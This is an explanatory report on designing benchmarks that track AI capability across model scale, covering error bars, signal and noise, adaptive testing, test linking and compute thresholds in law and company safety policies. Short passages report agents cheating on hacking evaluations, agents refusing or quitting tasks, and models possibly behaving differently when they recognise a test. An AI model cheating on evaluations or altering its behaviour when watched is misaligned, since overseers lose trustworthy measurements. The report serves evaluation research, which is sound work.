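A test that tracks change with scale has to give comparable results for models that differ greatly in ability, including models nobody has trained yet. Most benchmarks are built only to rank the models available when the benchmark is released. The findings so far suggest seven requirements for a test that can track change.

| Requirement | Reason | Cost |
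|---|---|---|
| Tasks from very easy to harder than any model can do | Small models score above zero and large ones stay below 100% | Many tasks reveal little about any one model |
| Partial credit or probabilities as well as pass marks | Progress shows before full success | Graders make mistakes, and many developers do not reveal probabilities |
| Published results for every task and attempt | Others can compare models task by task and find faulty tasks | Evaluators must hide the text of private tasks |
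| Fixed and reported budgets and harness | A change in score then comes from the model | Each extra budget means another set of runs, and one harness may not suit every model |
| Several models per family | Evaluators can separate the effect of size from that of the training recipe | Somebody has to train or release the smaller models |
| Private tasks | Developers cannot train on them | Outsiders cannot check them |
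| Forecasts recorded before the results | Forecasters cannot adjust their method to fit | Failures become public |

Giving partial credit on long tasks usually requires a judge, which is often another language model. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against the common practice of running statistics directly on a judge's raw scores. A judge that scores every model five points too high has little effect on the trend. But if it scores fluent writing too high, and larger models write more fluently, the measured trend will be too steep. Evaluators can estimate this bias by having people grade a random sample of each model's answers.

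### How precise is a score?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from all the questions it could have contained. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on the sample and its score on the full set. For questions marked right or wrong, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 5 points with 100 questions and 1.6 points with 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from 40% to 60% with 100 questions and from 47% to 53% with 1,000.

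The formula assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this with results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was only as precise as a test of about 1,000 independent questions. The same problem would affect an agent test with many tasks from one piece of software.

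Asking each question several times also reduces the standard error, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With 100 questions, the standard error falls from 5.0 points with one attempt per question to 4.1 with two and 3.5 with four. It never falls below 2.9, because repeated attempts do not change which questions are in the test. If the model answers without reasoning first, a tester can reach 2.9 without repeated attempts by scoring each question as the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

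### Comparing two models on the same questions

The same questions tend to be hard for two models from one family. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference between their scores on each question. Here are invented results for 1,000 questions.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 540 | 90 |
| Model A wrong | 60 | 310 |

Model A scores 63% and model B 60%. If a tester has only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points and the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to +7.3, so B might be the better model. If the tester has the results paired by question, the 850 questions on which the models agree add almost nothing to the error, so the standard error falls to 1.2 points and the interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) advises evaluators to declare a difference only when the two models' individual intervals do not overlap,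 but that rule would miss the difference between A and B.

Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. He says this assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, but his formula gives 727 questions in that case, and 969 corresponds to a correlation of about a third. Both figures assume that the tester knows each model's chance of success on each question. If the tester has only one right-or-wrong answer per question from each model, the test needs about 3,900 questions instead of 969. Few agent tests have nearly that many tasks, so agent tests usually can't detect small differences.

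### Signal and noise

Scores also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the choice of questions. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 saved versions of a training run. They defined two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models trained with similar compute

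noise = standard deviation / average score, across the last saved versions of one model

If the models' scores spread over ten points and one model's score typically moves by half a point, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 20.

To test whether this ratio identifies useful benchmarks, the researchers used models trained on 25 collections of text. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at 1 billion parameters. The ratio explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the ranking held, while signal or noise alone explained little.

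They also replaced the usual scores with bits per byte, which is the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length. The table shows how often rankings from 150-million-parameter models held at 1 billion parameters, where random guessing would be right half the time.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Rankings that held, usual score | Rankings that held, bits per byte |
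|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |

Small models do so badly on the two mathematics tests that their usual scores were useless for choosing training data. Bits per byte worked much better, but the last column compares bits per byte in small models with bits per byte in large ones, so predicting how many problems the larger model will solve still requires a second curve. Bits per byte also made some forecasts worse. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the relative error fell from 38.6% to 5.9% on GSM8K but rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test.

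A subset of a benchmark's questions can make a better test than the full set. A set of 16 MMLU subjects predicted rankings 2.6 points better than the whole test. Some of the other subjects have many wrong answer keys. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. Averaging the scores of a model's last few saved versions reduced forecast errors on 20 of 30 benchmarks, but outside evaluators rarely get those versions.

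Evaluators who track dangerous abilities should be careful about removing tasks this way. The method would discard a task that every current model fails, because it has no signal, but that task may be the first to show that a later model has crossed a threshold.

### Agent tests with few runs

A single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens, so evaluators may have fewer than 20 results per test. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the AI Security Institute's software for such cases. The software fits hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate each result partly from related ones.

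Suppose that earlier agents succeeded about 20% of the time on a type of task, and that the statistical model gives this evidence the weight of ten attempts. If a new agent succeeds in all its first three attempts, its estimated success rate is (2 + 3)/(10 + 3), or 38%. After 30 successes in 30 attempts, the estimate is 80%. In practice, evaluators set the weight partly from the data. Weighting earlier evidence keeps them from overreacting to a lucky run, but it also makes them slower to recognize a real jump in ability. They should therefore report the raw counts too, and run more attempts when the raw success rate differs from the estimate.

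The method also helps with thresholds. A developer might promise stronger safeguards once an agent's success rate reaches 25%, but an agent measured at 24.9% is hardly safer than one measured at 25.1%. It is more useful to report the probability that the true rate is above the threshold. An agent that solves 4 of 20 tasks has a measured rate of 20%, but there is a 37% probability that its true rate is above 25%, assuming every success rate was equally likely beforehand.

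In one example, researchers ran several models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the agents either passed every time or failed every time, so extra attempts at those tasks added almost no information. If the average score were 50%, the standard error from 1,650 runs would be close to 3.9 points, the figure for 165 independent results, rather than the 1.2 points expected from 1,650 independent results. Money for repeat runs is usually better spent on adding tasks, especially ones of intermediate difficulty.

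The mix of tasks has to stay the same as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Its overall score is 78%, but it would be about 66% with equal numbers of each type. Changing the mix between versions of a test could therefore produce a trend even if scores on each type of question stayed the same.

### Choosing questions to suit the model

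Another way to save money is to skip questions that are far too easy or too hard for the model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted a method from computerised school exams. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question with the most information:

information = a²P(1 − P)

In item response theory, a question with a discrimination of 1.5 carries 0.56 units of information if the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and 0.11 if the chance is 95%. It would take about five of the easier questions to provide as much information as one of the harder ones.

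The researchers estimated difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models, then tested the method on saved versions of six others. They measured how much a model's rank differed between two benchmarks that test the same ability.

| Questions per benchmark | Average error in rank, random questions | Average error in rank, adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 |
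| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 |

The method also avoided nearly all mislabelled questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set. Reaching a fixed precision took about 20 questions for one model early in training and more than 80 midway through. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studies similar rules for ending a test early and compares the shortened runs with full runs of 2,000 trials. Such rules should depend on the precision of the estimate, because a tester who stops as soon as the result looks good will overestimate the model.

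Adaptive tests have two drawbacks for tracking change with scale. Different models answer different questions, so evaluators lose much of the benefit of paired comparison unless they give every model a fixed core of questions. The method also stops working at the frontier, because questions that none of the 102 models answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety tests. The procedure should make comparing models' average behaviour more efficient. But it could make the tests worse at finding rare failures, because it avoids questions that a model nearly always passes, and those are the questions where a rare failure would occur.

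### Reading what the agents did

A pass rate can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (October 2025) examined 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's filter for policy violations in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks. Two called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required a call in every turn.

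Such differences can reverse a trend. For example, an older model might solve 40% of tasks and never refuse. A newer model that could solve 50% but refuses 30% of tasks at random would score only 35%. Evaluators should report refusals, broken tools and early exits separately for each model.

Evaluators also need to look for cheating. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. NIST, the US standards agency, says that CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, uses language models to search transcripts for cheating because there are too many for people to read. Evaluators should check such a tool on a sample that people have labelled, as the AI Security Institute advises. To track a trend, they should include transcripts from every model generation in that sample, because newer models may cheat in ways the tool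 does not recognise.

### When a test runs out

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen within a single training run. Hofmann and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 HellaSwag questions. When the questions were chosen at random, the model's accuracy showed no clear improvement over the last 30% of training, but when they were chosen adaptively, its estimated ability kept rising to the end.

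Suppose the best score on a test rises from 5% to 95% in a year. If the odds of success grow by a constant percentage each month, the score is between 10% and 90% for only about nine months. When the problems are all about equally hard, scores rise steeply as models improve, so the test separates models well but only for a short time. A wider range of difficulty would make the test last longer, but fewer of the problems would help measure any one model.

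Evaluators can continue a trend after a test saturates by linking it to a new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, links whole benchmarks, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Its estimates of model ability rose in a straight line over time, although the method does not use dates.

Putting some of the old tasks in the new test links the two tests more directly. Suppose 30 shared tasks have an average difficulty of 0.8 on the old scale and −1.2 on the new one. If the units are the same size, adding 2.0 converts new values to old ones, so a model with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale has an ability of 3.0 on the old one. The shared tasks should be hard enough that new models still sometimes fail them.

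The shared tasks also have to stay private. If newer models had trained on them, the tasks would look easier, perhaps −2.2 on the new scale. The conversion would then add 3.0 and overstate every new model's ability by a full unit. Evaluators can detect some leaks by checking each shared task separately, since a leaked task's difficulty will have dropped more than the others'.

### Recognition of tests and behaviour in real use

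Evaluation awareness can also distort a trend, mainly in tests of propensity. Evaluators cannot be sure that a model has not recognised a test, but they can measure whether obvious signs of testing change its behaviour. They could write two versions of each scenario, one with such signs, such as an invented company, and one based on records of real use. If misbehaviour differs between the versions by 2 points in a small model and 15 in a large one, a trend measured only on the obvious version would be misleading. If there is no difference, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests, so evaluators should also report how often it mentions testing in its reasoning.

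Measuring predictive validity, the degree to which a test predicts behaviour outside it, requires comparing test results with behaviour in deployment. Hofmann and colleagues compared benchmarks with other benchmarks, which is easier but gives less evidence about real use. For a test of software repair, evaluators could choose an outcome in advance, such as the share of a model's fixes that developers accept and do not reverse within 90 days. They would forecast that share from the test score before release, then check whether the forecast was more accurate than assuming the new model would match the previous model's rate.

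Checking whether test scores track real outcomes takes many models. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.28 to 0.99 with five models and 0.55 to 0.92 with 20. Users also give harder work to better models, so the share of accepted fixes could stay flat while ability rises. Evaluators would therefore have to compare real tasks of similar difficulty. The check is even harder for dangerous abilities, because safeguards prevent many of the outcomes and attackers hide others.

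### A plan for one capability

Here is how a developer could combine these methods to forecast one capability, repairing faults in unfamiliar software. The scores are invented.

**Models.** The developer trains models with 1, 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using the same recipe and 20 tokens per parameter. Each model takes nine times the compute of the one before, so the step up to the largest is within the tenfold range where forecasts have tended to work. The developer trains three copies of each of the two smallest models from different random seeds and averages their scores. Together, the extra copies use less than 3% of the compute of the largest run.

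**Tasks.** The test has 300 private faults from different programs. A skilled person takes 2 minutes, 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour, 3 hours or 8 hours to repair each one, and there are 50 faults at each length. Timing one person on every fault takes about 635 hours. Automatic tests check whether each repair works. The next version of the test will reuse 60 of the harder tasks so that scores on the two versions can be compared.

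**Budgets.** Every model attempts each task twice at each of three token limits (30,000, 300,000 and 3 million), always with the same harness. Including the extra copies, this comes to 14,400 runs and at most 16 billion tokens.

**Forecast.** The team fits a curve to the three smaller sizes:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = −2.5 + 0.9s + 0.5b

Here s is the number of steps up in model size and b the number of steps up in budget. The team publishes the last row of this table, along with its code and the rule below, before anyone tests the largest model.

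| Parameters | 30,000 tokens | 300,000 tokens | 3 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 8% | 12% | 18% |
| 3 billion | 17% | 25% | 35% |
| 9 billion | 33% | 45% | 57% |
| 27 billion (forecast) | 55% | 67% | 77% |

The forecast fails if the score with 300,000 tokens is more than 9 points from the predicted 67% (below 58% or above 76%). This margin covers the largest error in Krajewski and colleagues' results (5.6 points) plus one standard error (at most 2.9 points). The forecast also fails if its average error over the three budgets is larger than that of a straight line through the two preceding sizes, which predicts 49%, 65% and 79%.

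If the largest model scored 56%, 72% and 83%, the forecast would pass, with an average error of 4 points compared with 6 for the straight line. If it scored 80% with the middle budget, the forecast would be wrong, however close the other two scores were. The team can declare the result void only if refusals, cheating or broken tools affected more than 5% of attempts. Reviewers who have not seen the forecast judge this from the transcripts. A random guess between 0% and 100% would fall within the 18-point range almost one time in five, so the team would need to repeat the exercise on other model families before relying on the method.

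## How are scaling forecasts used in decisions about safety?

Some laws impose scrutiny and extra duties when a model's training compute exceeds a set number of operations, before anyone knows what the model can do. AI companies also use scaling forecasts as a reason to build safeguards before a dangerous ability arrives.

A trigger only has to separate the models worth examining from the rest, but a forecast used for preparation has to give a range of dates. Suppose a developer needs nine months to build safeguards against hacking and expects to need them in 18 months, give or take eight. To be ready by the earliest date in that range, it has to start next month. If the forecast were accurate to within two months, it could wait seven months before starting.

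### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* still gives this figure in the text as of 27 July 2026. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter reaches the threshold at about 290 billion parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters reaches it after about 24 trillion tokens.

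According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer then has to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the threshold suggests, and the Commission can also apply these duties to models below it. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since August 2026.

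California and New York use a higher threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10^26.

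*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends this approach on the grounds that compute correlates with risk, is easy to quantify and hard to evade, and is known before a model exists, because developers have to plan their compute budgets before training. Regulators can therefore ask questions before there is a model to test or users to count. The paper accepts that capability tests track risk better, and argues that those tests, rather than compute, should determine which safeguards a model needs.

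### Does compute still predict risk?

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She found no justification in the American or European policy for choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over any other number. Some risks, such as leaking memorised personal data, grow with model size, but they appear in models far below either threshold.

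Her main evidence is that small models now often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B with about 4% of the parameters. The comparison overstates her point a little, because the laws count operations, not parameters. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so the smaller model used roughly a fifth of the larger one's compute. A fivefold gap can still put the stronger model below a threshold and the weaker one above it.

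Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) attributes much recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, including fine-tuning, written reasoning and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output). The law mostly does not account for these techniques. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Typical fine-tuning uses less than 1%, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a low-compute fine-tune that made a model much better at hacking would almost never trigger those duties.

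Inference compute is a larger gap. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude:

effective compute = training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform almost like a model trained with 10^27 operations, although its training used a tenth of the EU's threshold. Ord adds that many ways of using extra inference stop helping long before that point.

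Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used benchmark results to test whether extra inference compute undermines training compute thresholds. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations used 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million to match them. The post describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a factor of 14 is about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Gains from extra tokens levelled off in every period, and models with more training compute did better at any token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference weakens training thresholds but does not invalidate them.

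That seems right for exam-style questions, which make up much of the data. It is less certain for long agent tasks, since the AI Security Institute's hacking results were still improving at 50 million tokens. The work also came from a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed banning training runs above 10^24 operations and so has a stake in such thresholds working.

The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports compute thresholds as a first filter but opposes using them to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Hooker's evidence is strong against using them for that decision. It also shows that the filter will miss some capable models, so somebody has to look for them below the threshold. The Commission can designate such models, but only if someone has tested them.

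A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it, although the Act requires an update when technology makes one necessary. Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile of each year's models and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile would keep the workload steady, but it would flag the same share of models each year, whether all of them were dangerous or none were. An index based on test results would lose the one clear advantage of compute, its availability before training.

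### From compute intervals to capability levels

Companies once used growth in compute to decide when to repeat their tests. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic tested for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute accounts for improvements in training methods, so if a new method reaches the same loss with half the operations, each operation counts double. Anthropic also wanted its tests to give warning while models were still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from having those abilities. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for tests at every twofold increase.

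These intervals relied on an implicit forecast that no ability could go from clearly absent to dangerous within a few multiples of compute. GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition took about 13 times the compute, so tests at fourfold steps would probably have detected the improvement partway. But using the intervals required calculating effective compute, which is much harder when a model improves through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning instead of lower loss on text.

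OpenAI and Anthropic now rely more on direct judgements of capability. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and the safeguards depend on whether the model reaches a level called High or Critical in areas such as biology and hacking. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 2026, is built around Risk Reports on its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned safeguards.

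These judgements have become difficult too. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of autonomous research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff to conclude that the model could not replace a junior researcher. A survey can pick up things that a benchmark misses, but nobody can fit a curve to it and outsiders cannot check it.

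### Published warnings and what followed

Both companies have published warnings that a dangerous ability was close:

| Warning | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025: the next model may well need stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 | 3 months |
| OpenAI, February 2025: models will soon be able to help novices create known biological threats | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 | 5 months |
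| OpenAI, December 2025: plan as if each new model could reach High in hacking | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 | 2 months |

All three warnings look correct, and they gave the companies some time to prepare. But each company applied the safeguards as a precaution, without establishing that the model had the ability. Each company also judged whether its own forecast had come true. None of the warnings included a test, a score and a probability set in advance, so they are weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts are. They also came only a few months ahead, when earlier models were already close to the level of concern.

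### How far does a forecast have to reach?

Anwar and colleagues ask about the range of task-specific scaling laws. If the purpose is to give warning, the required range depends on how fast compute grows and how much warning is needed. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At five times a year, a two-year warning requires a scaling law that stays accurate across a 25-fold (5 × 5) increase in compute. The table converts other ranges into time.

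| Range beyond the fitted models | Warning at 5 times a year | Warning at 4 times a year | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 6 months | Two methods that Anwar and colleagues discuss |
| 6.7 times | 14 months | 16 months | Krajewski and colleagues' score forecasts |
| 25 times | 24 months | 28 months | The two-year target |
| 100 times | 34 months | 40 months | The strict standard for power laws |

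Forecasts of ordinary test scores therefore currently give a little over a year's warning. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast much further ahead by using hints, but only on one mathematics benchmark. An error in the predicted score also shifts the predicted date of reaching a given score. If a score rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows fivefold a year, the score rises by 14 points a year, and an error of 5.6 points shifts the date by about five months.

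The factor of 25 is a starting point because it accounts only for growth in training compute. Better methods and more inference compute both widen the range. If better methods made each operation three times as effective every year, effective compute would grow 225-fold in two years. By Ord's rule, a hundredfold increase in inference compute adds 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about another factor of 25, which brings the total to roughly 630 even without better methods.

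Growth in training compute may also slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer and that investors will prefer smaller steps, although *AI in 2030* expects current growth to last until the end of the decade. If compute grew at half its present exponential rate, a two-year warning would require forecasting across only a fivefold increase in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives that growth in METR's time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute, so the horizon would also take twice as long to double. The paper's model assumes that progress in methods depends on investment in compute, and it would fail if AI systems began to improve those methods without more compute.

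A new model may not use more training compute. Transformer describes a trade-off between spending compute on the main training run, further training and inference, and reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 as a better reasoning model with less compute in the main run. A forecast based on main-run compute would have wrongly predicted a weaker model.

The sum also assumes a fixed training recipe, and few developers will still use today's recipe in two years. *AI in 2030* acknowledges that its method can extrapolate only on benchmarks where models have begun to improve, so it gives a minimum of what future systems will do. That minimum is useful for planning safeguards against abilities that are already improving, but it cannot rule out other new abilities.

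### Who can do this research?

Developers of open model families such as Pythia, OLMo and Delphi publish several model sizes or versions saved during training. Outsiders can use these to study whether results from small models predict those of larger ones, how much random seeds matter and whether a new scoring rule removes a jump in scores. But the largest Delphi model took about 10^23 operations to train, a hundredth of the EU's threshold and a thousandth of California's, so the best-controlled public evidence comes from models trained with far less compute than those the laws cover.

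Answering other questions requires data that only developers have. Outsiders rarely see smaller models in the same family as a frontier model, how much compute was used for reinforcement learning, or versions of the model from before and after that stage. They also lack the private conversations that OpenAI used to check its forecasts of failure rates. Regulators are better placed than academics to get this kind of data, because the Commission's AI Office can request documentation of a model's training process and computing resources. That would let it fit scaling curves that nobody outside the companies can fit today.

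Independent evaluators usually get a nearly finished model for a limited time, on the developer's terms. METR, for example, could publish its GPT-5.6 Sol results only with OpenAI's approval. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei proposed had been law in the EU since August 2025.

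For forecasting, when evaluators get access matters as much as how much access they get. An evaluator who gets access only after training can still measure the model's performance, but it is too late to forecast it. To make a forecast, the evaluator would need the smaller models' scores and training compute before the main run begins, and could then lodge the prediction with a third party until the large model is ready. The developer would not have to share any model parameters.
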